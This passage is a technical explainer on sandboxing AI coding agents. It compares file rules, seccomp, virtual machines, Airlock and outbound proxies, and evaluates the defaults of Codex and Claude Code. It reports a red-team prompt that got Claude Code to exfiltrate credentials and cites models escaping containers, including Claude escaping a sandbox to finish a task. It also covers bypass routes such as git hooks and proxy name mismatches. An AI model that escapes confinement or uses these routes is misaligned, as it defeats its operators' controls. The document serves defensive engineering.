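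### The example agent's rule set

Suppose that the developer's repository is in `~/shop`. A strict rule set for the agent's shell commands could handle all the file rights mentioned so far and grant the following:

| Path | Rights granted |
|---|---|
| `~/shop` | Read, list, execute, write, truncate, create, delete, move |
| `/usr` and `/lib` | Read, list, execute |
| Selected settings files in `/etc` | Read |
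| A temporary directory made for this session | Read, list, write, truncate, create, delete |
| `/dev/null`, a device that discards output | Read, write |

The agent has no access to any other path, including the rest of the home directory. In the two conditions, `/usr`, `/lib` and the selected settings make up R. The temporary directory is in W, although it is outside the repository, because compilers and other tools write intermediate files there. The developer could grant access to all of `/tmp` instead, but other programs on the laptop also use that directory.

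When the agent reads a source file (action 1), the kernel looks for grants on the file and on the directories above it. It finds the grant on `~/shop`, and the developer's ordinary permissions also allow the read, so it succeeds.

The kernel blocks the agent from reading the SSH key in `~/.ssh` (action 2) because no rule covers the file or any directory above it. The same restriction applies to Python scripts and test runners that the agent starts, and to commands that try to reach the key through a symbolic link in the workspace.

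Editing a source file (action 3) can take more than the right to write. A program that overwrites a file usually needs to truncate it too. Other programs write a new file and rename it over the old one, which also requires rights to create and delete files. The rule on `~/shop` grants all of these, so the edit succeeds. The rule set blocks a change to a development tool elsewhere in the home directory (action 4) because no rule grants writing there.

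These results hold for shell commands and their descendants. A harness's built-in file tools need equivalent limits of their own.

### What Codex and Claude Code allow by default

Neither product is as strict as this example. The table shows their defaults for shell commands on a developer's computer, according to documentation from May 2026.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | On | Off until the user enables it |
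| Reads | Almost anywhere | Almost anywhere, apart from denied directories |
| Writes | The workspace and temporary directories | The working directory and its subdirectories |
| Read-only paths inside the workspace | `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` | None named, though users can add them |
| Network | Off | Approved domains only |

OpenAI's default is meant to let Codex work without constant approvals while preventing it from changing files elsewhere on the computer or sending data out. Before the Windows sandbox existed, Wiesen says, users had to approve nearly every command, even reads, or give Codex full access. He argues that a coding agent must be able to use shells, package managers, build tools and whatever else the task needs.

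Codex also recommends the mode that can write to the workspace for folders under version control, and read-only mode elsewhere. The likely reason is that version control makes it easier for users to undo its edits.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) also argues that people stop reading approvals when there are too many, and reports a large fall in prompts once the company used the sandbox internally. It also claims that a compromised Claude Code cannot steal the user's SSH keys. With default settings, a sandboxed command can read the keys, so only the network limits prevent theft. Anthropic's own documentation warns that data can be sent out through broad approved domains such as `github.com`, so the claim is too strong unless the user also denies access to the keys.

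The two products also differ when enforcement fails. If the sandbox cannot start, for instance because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. Administrators can make it refuse instead by setting `failIfUnavailable`. OpenAI's *Permissions*, which covers a newer, still experimental way to configure Codex, describes a safer behavior on macOS, where Codex refuses to run a command if the system cannot enforce the selected policy. Claude Code may also ask the user's permission to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, but users can disable this option.

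How much an agent can change depends partly on how large a workspace the user or employer chooses. OpenAI's published settings for its own use of Codex exclude the full-access mode but make all of `~/development` writable. This spares employees some approvals, but it also lets an agent working on one project change every other project in that directory. A narrower list of writable directories would prevent this but require more approvals when a task spans several repositories.

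### The dispute over reads

The case for open reads is that development tools depend on files scattered across the computer. A compiler reads libraries and header files from system directories. Language tools often keep compilers, downloaded packages and settings in the home directory, next to the user's keys. If the sandbox blocks one of these files, the build may fail in a way that neither the agent nor the developer easily understands. Wiesen's experience with separate accounts on Windows supports this argument, because OpenAI had to restore broad read access to make ordinary commands work.

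Giving a sandboxed command the developer's read access exposes every secret the developer can read. Turning off the network greatly reduces the risk of a leak but does not eliminate it. The harness adds a command's output to the next prompt, so a key that the agent prints goes to the model's provider. The agent could also copy a key into a workspace file, which the developer might later publish with the rest of the code. The risk is more direct once the agent has network access to install packages or call a service.

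The least restrictive way to limit an agent's reads is a blocklist, which allows all reads except those from a few sensitive paths, such as `~/.ssh`. It rarely breaks anything, but secrets stored outside the listed paths remain readable.

Codex can refuse reads of all files whose names end in `.env`, which often contain a project's passwords. On Linux and Windows, it may have to search for these files before the sandbox starts, and a setting limits how many levels of directories it searches. A `.env` file in a deeper directory would remain readable, so the limit needs to cover the project's deepest directory, or the user needs to list the exact paths.

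A stricter method blocks reads of the whole home directory and then allows reads of the project. Anthropic's documentation gives a two-line configuration that does this for Claude Code. The configuration must go in the project's settings, where "." means the project directory. In the user's settings, "." means Claude Code's own settings directory, so the project would stay unreadable.

Codex's experimental profiles can go further and deny access to the entire disk except the workspace and a minimal set of paths that common tools need, which is close to the example rule set.

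There is little evidence on how much breaks under strict rules. Wang and Zheng ran `python3`, `make`, `node` and `pytest` without modification in Sandlock, once they had granted each tool its temporary directories. This suggests that strict rules require some adjustment but do not make ordinary development impossible. But four tools are a small sample, and Wang and Zheng leave a systematic study for later.

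Denying access to the home directory and reopening specific parts of it seems the better default, because most of a developer's secrets are there, while system directories hold mainly software that anyone can download. Salaün's general advice for Landlock is similar. He recommends granting rights on specific subdirectories rather than on the whole home directory. Developers who keep compilers in their home directory would need to add those paths, probably once for each tool. Product makers have an incentive to avoid even this inconvenience, since users may turn the sandbox off when a build fails.

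### Protecting files inside the workspace

The condition written(p) ⊆ W is not enough on its own, because some files in W are unsafe to change if other programs act on their contents later. For example, the version-control program Git keeps its settings in the `.git` directory, along with hooks, which are scripts it runs on events such as a commit. If an agent alters a hook, the developer's next commit can run the new version outside the sandbox. Codex therefore makes `.git` read-only. It also protects `.agents` and its own settings directory, `.codex`.

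A harness's settings also need protection from edits. Claude Code combines the writable paths listed in administrator, user and project settings. The project settings file is inside the workspace, so an edit to it could add writable paths. Users can prevent this by adding the file to the sandbox's list of paths that commands may not write to.

In some repositories, `.git` is a file that points to a directory elsewhere, so Codex protects both the file and the directory. The documentation describes protection for `.agents` and `.codex` only when they already exist as directories, so a developer can create them before the first session. It also describes these protected paths as lying directly beneath a writable directory. Read literally, this means that making a parent folder of many repositories writable would not protect the `.git` directory in each of them. Listing each repository as a separate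 writable directory would protect them.

Creating a commit writes to `.git`, so the protection also stops a Codex agent from committing its work from inside the sandbox. The developer has to approve the command or make the commit.

Landlock is poorly suited to exceptions of this kind. A rule that allows writing in `~/shop` also allows it in `~/shop/.git`, and no other rule in the set can remove that access. The developer could instead allow writing in each of the other subdirectories and omit `.git`, but then the agent could not create files at the top level of the project. A rule allowing the agent to create files there would also apply to `.git`.

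In *Implement LANDLOCK_ADD_RULE_NO_INHERIT*, posted to the Linux kernel mailing list in May 2026, a developer proposed solving this with a flag that would make a file or subdirectory ignore the rights granted on the directories above it. The developer's examples were `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that a shell runs when it starts, and `~/.ssh`, both inside an otherwise writable home directory. Landlock's tenth version, which Salaün documented in June, does not include the flag.

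Bubblewrap can already handle these exceptions by mounting the workspace with write access and then mounting `.git` again on top, read-only. Seatbelt profiles can also handle them on macOS. According to OpenAI's *codex-core*, Codex's profile keeps `.git` and `.codex` read-only within writable directories.

A list of protected files cannot fully prevent an agent's edits from running outside the sandbox, because people also run the source code it writes. OpenAI warns that build steps, package-manager hooks and other scripts may later run outside the sandbox. An agent that maintains a repository has to edit some of these files. The practical fix is to review changes to them before running them, and to run the project's tests inside the sandbox.

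### Writes that can be previewed or undone

Whoever writes a file rule has to decide in advance which writes are acceptable. *Copy-on-write* systems postpone that decision by leaving the original files unchanged and storing the agent's changes in a separate layer. When a sandboxed program reads a file, it gets the changed version if there is one and the original if not, so the agent can edit code and then test it as usual.

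Sandlock provides this feature without requiring administrator rights. A supervisor process intercepts file operations and redirects writes to another directory. At the end of a run, the user can merge the changes into the real files, discard them, or keep them separate for inspection. A preview mode shows the effects of a command without applying them. The idea is older than coding agents. Wang and Zheng cite Mbox, a 2013 system that also placed a temporary layer over a user's files and let the user commit the result.

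Capturing writes would have helped the user whose agent deleted a folder of family photographs. The deletion would have appeared in a list of pending changes while the photographs were still on the disk. Version control helps less here because it can restore only files someone has added to it.

The method complements file rules but does not replace them. It does not stop an agent from reading a key, and it gives little protection to a user who approves a long list of changes without reading it. Combining it with file rules can also require care. Linux's built-in layered file system, OverlayFS, presents the original files and the changes as one merged directory. According to Salaün, Landlock treats that directory as separate from the layers beneath it, so a rule on the original files does not restrict access through the merged view. The rules must name the directory that the agent uses.

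Discarding the example agent's file changes would not undo its effects outside the file system, such as rows deleted from the production database. Wang and Zheng note that Sandlock captures file changes but not network traffic, and they suggest holding outgoing web requests until the user accepts the rest of the work. This would be awkward for an agent that needs the reply to one request before choosing its next step.

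## System calls, the shared kernel and virtual machines

File rules cover only part of what a process can ask the kernel to do. Linux has more than 300 system calls. Besides opening files, they start processes, map memory, change network settings and load new code into the kernel. Each call runs kernel code that has full control of the machine. If that code contains a flaw, an agent confined to its workspace might exploit it to take over the kernel and switch off the file rules.

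An operator can reduce this exposure by removing the privileges that some calls require, filtering the calls, or having a different kernel handle them.

### Why the kernel refuses to load a module

On older Unix systems, a process running as root, the administrator account, skipped most permission checks, while every other process was subject to all of them. Linux splits root's power into about 40 *capabilities*, which a process can hold separately. `CAP_CHOWN` lets a process change the owner of any file, `CAP_NET_ADMIN` lets it reconfigure the network, and `CAP_SYS_MODULE` lets it load and unload kernel modules. The split is uneven because `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` covers mounting file systems and a long list of unrelated operations, so a program that holds it has much of root's power.

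In the running example, the agent tries to load a module (action 7) by starting a program that calls `init_module` or `finit_module`. The kernel first checks whether the process holds `CAP_SYS_MODULE`. The agent's shell runs under the developer's ordinary account and has no capabilities to pass on, so the kernel returns an error without examining the module.

This works only while the agent remains an ordinary user. The `sudo` command starts with root's privileges whoever launches it, and some developers configure it to skip the password. In the fourth step of the Landlock sequence, a program turns on a process setting called `no_new_privs`. Nothing the process starts afterwards can gain privileges, so `sudo` stops working. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar restriction in a container for agents, which runs as an unprivileged user with every capability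 dropped and no way to regain them.

Programs in a container sometimes run as root. Docker does not give them `CAP_SYS_MODULE` by default, and in a rootless container, which an ordinary user can start, root's capabilities apply only inside the container. In both cases, the programs cannot load kernel modules. Docker's privileged mode grants every capability, so agents should not run in it.

### What a seccomp filter receives

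Capabilities guard only the operations that Linux reserves for administrators. For the rest there is seccomp, a Linux feature with which a process attaches a small filter program to itself. The kernel runs the filter at every system call, before it carries out the call, and gives it a fixed record:

- the number of the system call;
- the processor architecture;
- the address of the instruction that made the call;
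- up to six arguments, as raw numbers.

Depending on the filter's verdict, the kernel carries out the call, returns an error, kills the process, or passes the call to a supervisor, a separate process that decides. If a process has several filters, the kernel runs them all and applies the strictest verdict. As with Landlock, an ordinary process can install a filter after setting `no_new_privs`. The process cannot remove the filter, and every process it starts inherits the filter.

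To refuse action 7 on an ordinary PC, a filter would return an error for call numbers 175 (`init_module`) and 313 (`finit_module`). This duplicates the capability check, but the filter would still refuse the calls if the agent became root. Filters need the architecture field because call numbers vary between processors. For example, `openat` is 257 on 64-bit PCs and 56 on 64-bit Arm machines.

A filter can sometimes decide from a system call's raw arguments alone. The first argument of `socket`, the call that prepares a connection, is a number that identifies the type of connection, so a filter can allow internet connections and refuse other types. Abdollahi and colleagues relaxed one such rule so that a helper process running beside the agent could use the connection type that carries traffic out of a virtual machine.

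Deciding which calls to allow is harder. Snowflake, a data company, used to run its customers' Python, Java and Scala code behind an allowlist of system calls. According to Snowflake's *Rebuilding Snowpark's Execution Sandbox with gVisor* (2026), popular Python packages kept making calls that were not on the list. For each failure, engineers had to find the blocked call in the logs and decide whether it was safe to add. Some workloads had a legitimate need for a call that was too dangerous to allow, so no allowlist could both support them and stay safe.

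Sandlock, the Linux sandbox for agent code, instead blocks a set of system calls that Landlock does not govern and lets most others go straight to the kernel. This breaks fewer tools, which matters when nobody knows beforehand what the agent will run. But as with any blocklist, a dangerous call missing from the set reaches the kernel.

### Why a filter cannot judge a path

A program that calls `openat` passes a number for the starting directory, the memory address of the path, some flags, and the permissions for any new file. The filter receives the address but cannot read the path stored there, so it may be unable to tell a request for a source file from a request for the private SSH key. Newer calls put even simple values in memory that the filter cannot read. The older `clone` call takes its options as a plain number that a filter can check, but `clone3` takes them in a block of memory.

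A supervisor can read that memory, but if it approves the path and lets the call continue, the kernel reads the memory again, and another thread of the same program may have changed the path in between. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw. Wang and Zheng credit Tal Garfinkel with a 2003 catalogue of the hazards of intercepting system calls, including such races. Landlock avoids the problem because it makes its decision inside the kernel, based on the file the kernel actually found.

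### How Sandlock divides the work

Sandlock makes each decision as early as it soundly can. It can make some decisions before a command starts, such as which directories the command may write to, and Landlock and the seccomp filter enforce these in the kernel. Other decisions depend on what the command does, such as which server it tries to contact, and for these the filter passes the system call to a supervisor.

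For each command, Sandlock creates a new process, which applies its Landlock rules and then its filter. The new process starts the command only after the supervisor, which runs in the parent process, signals that it is ready.

When the command tries to connect to a server, the kernel pauses the call and notifies the supervisor. The supervisor copies the destination address once and checks the copy against an allowlist. If the address is on the list, the supervisor makes the connection itself, using that copy and a duplicate of the command's socket. The original call never resumes, so later changes to the command's memory have no effect.

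The call that starts a program requires a different method, because the command's own process has to carry it out. Sandlock freezes every thread and process that could alter the call's arguments, reads the arguments, and lets the call proceed. If it cannot freeze those threads and processes, it refuses the call.

This lets Sandlock handle a task that needs the network to install packages but not to run tests. A developer can register a function that Sandlock runs when a new program starts, and the function can withdraw network access as soon as the test runner starts. Wang and Zheng warn against using such a function to block programs by name, since hostile code can rename or reimplement a tool. A program's name is useful only as a sign that the task has entered a new phase.

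Sandlock can also split a task into stages with different permissions and connect them with a pipe, a channel that carries one program's output to the next. In Wang and Zheng's example, the first stage reads a private file and the second converts the text to capitals, without access to the directory that holds the file. A similar split could deny network access to any stage that reads untrusted content. But a hijacked first stage can still choose what it sends down the pipe, and the developer has to divide the task sensibly.

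The supervisor also handles limits on memory and the number of processes. Wang and Zheng consider these limits adequate for buggy code but recommend *cgroups*, the kernel's own resource limits, against code that tries to exhaust the machine's resources.

Sandlock gave the expected result in all ten checks, which included reads and writes outside the permitted directories and a connection to a server that was not on the allowlist. This is evidence that the rules work as written, but a different test would be needed to show whether Sandlock can resist a skilled attacker.

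### What 200 short commands cost

Wang and Zheng argue that containers and virtual machines start too slowly for agents, which run many short commands. The table multiplies the approximate start-up times they report by 200, as if each of 200 commands started a new sandbox. Firejail is a launcher similar to bubblewrap, Firecracker is Amazon's microVM software, and gVisor is a substitute kernel from Google.

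| Option | Start-up time | Total for 200 commands |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms | 1.2 s |
| bubblewrap or firejail | 30 ms | 6 s |
| Firecracker | 100 ms | 20 s |
| gVisor | 200 ms | 40 s |
| Rootless Docker | 300 ms | 60 s |

The figures are rough. Wang and Zheng timed only Sandlock and ordinary Docker themselves. Docker took roughly a quarter of a second per command, about 44 times as long as Sandlock. Wang and Zheng also developed Sandlock, so they have an interest in the result.

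Agents spend most of their time waiting for the model, so a minute of start-up time adds little to a run. In tests by Abdollahi and colleagues, an agent waited about 6.5 seconds for the model at each step. If each of the 200 commands took one step, the agent would wait about 22 minutes for the model, and even rootless Docker would add less than 5% to that. Start-up time matters more when one step launches many commands.

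Starting the sandbox once and keeping it for the whole session makes the startup delay negligible, at 0.1 seconds for Firecracker. But all the commands then share one environment. A package that the agent installs early can affect everything it runs later, and the limits must be broad enough for every command unless something tightens them during the session. Sandlock's speed is an advantage for developers who want a separate policy for each command.

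### Which kernel answers the agent

Containers and the operating-system sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code share the host's kernel. A container looks like a separate computer because it has its own view of files, processes and the network, but its programs make system calls to the same kernel as the developer's editor.

gVisor puts a substitute kernel in between. Snowflake, which replaced its allowlist with gVisor, explains that a user-space process called the Sentry intercepts the system calls and reimplements most of the Linux kernel's interface. The Sentry handles most calls itself and forwards a small, controlled set to the host kernel. A program can then use a call that would be too dangerous to expose on the host, because the Sentry provides its own version.

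gVisor's substitute kernel doesn't behave exactly like Linux. Linux limits each process to 65,530 *virtual memory areas*, the records it keeps of the process's memory. A memory-intensive Python workload at Snowflake normally used a few hundred of these, but under gVisor it used more than 500 times as many, which caused crashes. A bug in gVisor's program loader also crashed some Python packages. Snowflake completed its migration after dealing with these problems, but developers with unusual build tools may run into others.

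A virtual machine runs its own kernel, called the guest kernel. Software called a hypervisor uses features of the processor to isolate the virtual machine from the host, and supplies it with virtual devices such as a disk and a network card. An agent in the virtual machine makes its system calls to the guest kernel. To reach the host, it would usually have to take over that kernel and then exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or a virtual device. A microVM is a virtual machine with very few virtual devices, so it starts faster and exposes less host code. Docker's hosted sandboxes for coding agents use microVMs, according to InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026).

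The choice of boundary changes what happens when the agent tries to load a kernel module.

| Boundary | What has to work to protect the host | Result of action 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared kernel (containers, bubblewrap, Sandlock) | The whole host kernel and the sandbox's settings | Refused unless the agent holds `CAP_SYS_MODULE` |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | The Sentry and the part of the host kernel it uses | Refused by the Sentry |
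| Separate kernel (microVMs, full VMs) | The hypervisor, virtual devices and processor | May succeed, but only in the guest kernel |
| Separate hardware-isolated VMs (Airlock) | The processor, its firmware and a second VM that enforces the rules | May succeed in the agent's VM, while the second VM goes on enforcing the rules |

An agent that loads a kernel module inside a virtual machine could switch off any rules the guest kernel enforces. Limits that must hold even if the guest is compromised therefore need to be enforced outside the virtual machine.

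### Airlock: the enforcement point in a second virtual machine

Abdollahi and colleagues, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, built Airlock on OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for isolating and managing agents. OpenShell already separates the agent from the part that makes policy decisions. Users give their policies and credentials to a gateway, which starts a supervisor for each agent. The agent runs in a sandbox with a *broker*, a small unprivileged process that starts the agent, limits its file access with Landlock and uses seccomp to intercept its attempts to open connections. The broker forwards those attempts to the supervisor. The compute driver sets up the sandbox and blocks every network route except the one to the supervisor.

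This separation fails if both sides depend on a kernel that the agent has taken over. Airlock therefore puts each side in its own *confidential virtual machine*, whose memory and processor state the hardware protects even from the host's operating system. The agent, its tools and the broker run in one, and the supervisor runs in the other, called the Airlock VM.

The agent's machine has no usable disk or network card. It has one virtual device for connections and one for files, and the Airlock VM serves both. Modified firmware stops it from sharing memory with the host. The Airlock VM checks each file request and each new connection against the user's policy, so the limits hold even if the agent controls its own kernel. It also sends a log to an append-only service outside the computer, so all but the last few seconds of the log survive if an attacker later takes over the Airlock VM.

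Airlock relies on the processor, its firmware and everything in the Airlock VM, including a full Linux kernel. Abdollahi and colleagues wanted a small trusted computing base, but Airlock's still contains a great deal of code. Its advantage is mainly that the agent can reach little of that code. Abdollahi and colleagues also assume that the user will choose sensible policies, and they exclude physical attacks, denial of service and the misuse of approved remote services. For example, Airlock would not stop an agent that is allowed to delete database rows (action 8) from deleting them. The design reduces covert channels, through which an agent might pass information to a cooperating host, but does not eliminate them.

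To measure the cost, Abdollahi and colleagues gave OpenClaw 12 tasks and ran each six times on Airlock and six times on ordinary OpenShell in a single confidential virtual machine:

- Average time per task rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. With the external log switched on it was 95.0 seconds, about 11% above the original.
- Time spent on local work, such as shell commands and file access, rose by a third, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds.

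Separate tests without the agent measured the speed of the two virtual devices. Data moved between the two machines at speeds 51–70% lower than between two processes in one machine. Most file operations lost 14% or less of their speed, but small writes that had to reach the disk before the program continued took 2.5 times as long.

The increase in total time is uncertain because the agent took a different number of steps from run to run. Disk-heavy tasks finished slightly faster on Airlock, where the agent took fewer steps on average. The increase in local time is better evidence of the overhead, though users would notice it less because model calls took over 70% of total time.

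No commercial processor with the Arm features Airlock needs was available, so the timings come from a development board that imitates them in software. Abdollahi and colleagues expect lower costs on real hardware. Moving the design to Intel or AMD processors would require those companies' cooperation. Airlock shows that the design can work, but developers cannot yet use it to protect an ordinary laptop.

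### The user's own environment or a separate kernel

*Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) makes OpenAI's case for confining commands in the user's existing environment instead of a container or virtual machine. OpenAI rejected Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, because it would have needed its own setup and a bridge to the user's real project and tools, though Wiesen accepted that it offered much stronger isolation.

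The objection has force because a developer who has spent months configuring compilers and databases would have to reproduce much of that setup in the guest and keep the two in sync. Some work cannot move at all, since a Linux guest cannot run build tools that exist only for macOS or Windows. The approach also extends beyond the agent's own shell, as users can now apply Codex's `codex sandbox` command to an MCP server.

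The first reason to use a separate kernel is file access. A virtual machine starts with no files from the host, and the user adds the project, so the agent cannot reach the SSH key (action 2) or the development tools in the home directory (action 4) unless somebody shares the directories that contain them. This is in effect an allowlist by default, and it is useful even if no agent ever attacks a kernel. An operating-system sandbox starts with everything the developer can read, so somebody has to remove access to the secrets.

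The other argument concerns kernel flaws, which Wang and Zheng treat as out of scope. They say a microVM remains the right choice for running hostile code from many customers on shared machines. Whether a laptop needs the same protection depends on how well agents can find and exploit such flaws. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, found that leading models reliably escape containers with common configuration mistakes. Their latest update reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview saturates the public benchmark. An agent may also try to escape without an attacker prompting it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task.

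Abdollahi and colleagues cite cases in which agents escaped virtual machines too, through misconfiguration and software bugs. An agent with write access to a shared workspace can also alter code that the developer may later run on the host. Security software on an employee's computer cannot monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs from its virtual machine afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

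An operating-system sandbox with strict file rules seems reasonable for a developer who watches the agent work on a familiar project. The case for a separate kernel is stronger when the agent runs unattended, because nobody is there to notice an escape, or when it handles code from strangers, which may be hostile. Separate kernels are also becoming more convenient. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, released prototypes that let Claude Code, Codex and another agent, Pi, run every command in a Linux sandbox that can reach only the folders and servers the user allows. One version uses WebAssembly, a portable format for running code in isolation. The others use Apple Containers and QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines.

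### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of three products. Its chat product, claude.ai, runs the code it writes in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. The agent can't access the user's computer, so the boundary mainly protects Anthropic's infrastructure and isolates customers from one another. This setup limits the damage the agent can do, but also its usefulness, since it has no lasting workspace.

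Claude Code's sandbox shares the kernel of the developer's machine. A process outside the sandbox determines whether the limits apply to each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can cause that process to run a command without the limits. Anthropic accepts this risk partly because the typical user is a developer who can read shell commands and judge a request. For unattended work, it offers a ready-made development container.

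Claude Cowork is a desktop product for general office work. Its users may be unable to judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic gave it a full virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The virtual machine can access only the workspace folder that the user selects and a `.claude` folder. Users can share a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without deletion. The last option would have saved the family photographs that an agent deleted in another incident.

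In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no outside process could grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable. Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host and kept code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help fix the fault. It also moved local MCP servers to the host, because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and some needed to communicate with other local programs.

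Anthropic says that moving the agent loop to the host had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits which files and network the agent's code can reach. That is convincing for shell commands but less so for the product as a whole, since software that handles untrusted text now runs on the host, where a local MCP server can do whatever its user's account allows. Airlock keeps the agent and its tools inside the restricted machine and moves only the supervisor out, which is safer but gives up the convenience that Anthropic wanted.

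These choices match the strength of isolation to the user's ability to supervise. This principle explains why Cowork needs a boundary that doesn't rely on the user to approve exceptions, but it justifies the weaker boundary around Claude Code less well. A developer can read `make test` without knowing what the command will do, and developers' laptops often hold keys to production systems. OpenAI offers a better justification, which is that coding agents need the developer's own tools.

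Anthropic reports that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor have been dependable across its products, and that the component that failed was a proxy it had written itself to check where the agent's network traffic was going.

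## Outbound proxies and credentials kept outside the sandbox

An outbound proxy, the component that failed at Anthropic, is a relay outside the sandbox through which all the sandbox's network traffic must pass. The proxy can refuse a connection, record it, or attach a credential that the agent never holds. It complements file rules, which limit what an agent may read but not where it may send the contents.

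### Why a file rule needs a network rule

As before, let read(p) contain every file that the agent's process p and its descendants read. Let reach(p) contain every destination to which they can send data. Each possible leak pairs a file with a destination, so

leaks(p) ⊆ read(p) × reach(p)

Denying an agent access to the SSH key prevents it from sending the key to any destination. But the agent has to read the source code it works on, so the only way to keep that code from leaving the sandbox is to limit the destinations the agent can reach.

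An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 had neither limit in place. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine setup work, and the employee ran it. The prompt told Claude Code to read cloud credentials from the home directory and send them to an outside server, which it did in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so the figure is not a general failure rate. Detection is difficult in this case because the instruction came from the user, so a filter that looks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to find. Either a file rule covering the credentials or a network rule blocking the server would have prevented the theft.

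NVIDIA's red team treats outbound network control as mandatory but blocking reads outside the workspace as only recommended. That order is sensible if an organisation can manage only one, because network control also protects secrets that nobody remembered to list. The red team says network control also makes it harder for an attacker to open a remote shell, a connection for typing commands on the victim's computer.

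### One request through an outbound proxy

Suppose the agent uses `curl`, a program that makes web requests, to read a bug report from GitHub's API at `api.github.com`. According to Anthropic, the first three steps below always apply in Claude Code's sandbox, and the next two apply only with a proxy that decrypts traffic.

1. The command has no direct route to the network. On Linux it runs in a network namespace, a private view of the network, with no outside connection. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks connections other than the one to the proxy. Environment variables, which are settings that a program inherits when it starts, tell `curl` where the proxy is.
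2. `curl` asks the proxy for a connection to `api.github.com`, and the proxy checks that name against its lists of allowed and denied domains.
3. The proxy looks up the name's address. It refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses, such as the one from which a cloud server can obtain its own credentials.
4. A decrypting proxy reads the request and checks its method (`GET` to fetch, `POST` to send), its host and its path.
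5. It adds a credential if the rules call for one, encrypts the request again and forwards it.
6. The proxy can log the request. Without decryption, the log can contain the destination but not the contents.

The environment variables only point programs to the proxy, and the sandbox enforces its use by having no other network route. A program that ignores the variables therefore cannot connect, even to an allowed host. Most database drivers ignore them, so the sandbox would usually stop the agent from deleting rows in the production database (action 8) through an ordinary driver. As a workaround, Anthropic suggests running the script that needs the database outside the sandbox, with the user's approval each time. The script then has the developer's full access, and the agent may be able to edit it. A tool outside the sandbox that accepts only the necessary queries would be safer.

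Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends the same arrangement for containers. The operator starts the container without a network and gives it one socket, connected to a proxy on the host. A microVM can use a direct channel to the host instead of the socket.

Wang and Zheng's Sandlock looks up each allowed hostname once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps that address for the whole run. An attacker who controls an allowed hostname therefore can't redirect it later to a machine inside the developer's network. But users have to list every host, because a pattern such as `*.example.com` has no single address to look up.

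Claude Code's list of allowed domains starts empty. In manual mode, when a command first contacts a new host, the user decides whether to allow it and can save the permission for the session or for later sessions too. NVIDIA's red team considers this inadequate and wants fresh approval for every connection outside the rules. Claude Code's auto mode comes closer to that. The agent lists the hosts a command needs, a separate model reviews them with the command, and approval lasts only while the command runs. Successive commands still share a workspace, so a command without network access can leave data there for a later one that has it. Denying every command access to secrets prevents them from leaking this way, but doesn't protect source code.

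The domain list, like the sandbox's file rules, covers only shell commands, so it does not limit Claude Code's own web tool or local MCP servers. Anthropic advises users who want one network rule for everything to run the whole harness inside a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime.

The rules also have no effect if the sandbox never starts. GitLab, which hosts code repositories, uses Anthropic's runtime for agents on its customers' build machines. If the machine lacks the necessary privileges, the agent runs anyway, without network rules, and the only sign is a warning in the log. Administrators can now make the job fail in that case. GitLab also recommends testing the rules with a job that tries to reach various destinations and prints the results, which is worth doing with any of these products.

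### How an outbound proxy differs from a WAF

A WAF protects an application from its clients. An outbound proxy sits on the client's side, where it protects outside systems from the agent and keeps the agent's data from leaving.

A general-purpose WAF relies mostly on blocklists, but an agent's legitimate destinations are few enough to list, so an outbound proxy can refuse everything else. When an agent uploads stolen source code to a code-hosting service, the service's WAF receives a valid request from a valid account, and only the proxy's operator knows that the agent had no reason to upload anything there.

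A WAF and an outbound proxy also decrypt traffic in different ways. A website's operator can give the WAF the site's private key, but GitHub will not give its key to a developer's proxy. The proxy therefore has to present its own certificate, and the sandbox has to accept it.

### Port, domain and HTTP rules

| Rule | What it checks | Where | What it still lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port | The port number, such as 443 for encrypted web traffic | The kernel, through Landlock | Traffic to any server on that port |
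| Domain | The name of the host | The proxy, without decryption | Any request to that host |
| HTTP | Method, host and path | A proxy that decrypts encrypted traffic | Any data inside a permitted request |

Port rules add the least overhead. Sandlock has the kernel enforce them, which adds no measurable overhead per connection. Landlock's port rules cover only TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. Port rules do little to prevent leaks, because nearly every website uses port 443.

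A domain rule is much narrower, but a program may be able to bypass it if the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic. Such a proxy can check only the domain name the program supplies. Many unrelated websites share servers, and the server uses a name inside the encrypted request to select the site. If the two names differ, the request may reach a site that isn't on the allowlist. A decrypting proxy prevents this by comparing the two names.

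HTTP rules can distinguish reading from sending. In the GitHub example, a rule could allow only `GET` requests for one repository's bug reports, which would block requests that publish text. A `GET` request can still carry data out in its URL, which the agent writes, so rules should name exact paths where possible.

To apply HTTP rules to encrypted connections, the proxy needs its own certificate authority, which the operator adds to the sandbox's list of trusted authorities. When a program opens an encrypted connection, the server presents a certificate, and the program accepts it if an authority it trusts has signed it. The proxy can therefore present a certificate for `api.github.com` that programs in the sandbox will accept.

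Anyone who obtains the authority's private key can impersonate any website to those programs, so the key must stay outside the sandbox. Nono, an open-source sandbox for agents, creates a new authority for each session. It decrypts traffic only to hosts that need path rules or an injected credential, and passes other connections through encrypted. Both choices limit what an attacker would gain from a stolen key or a compromised proxy.

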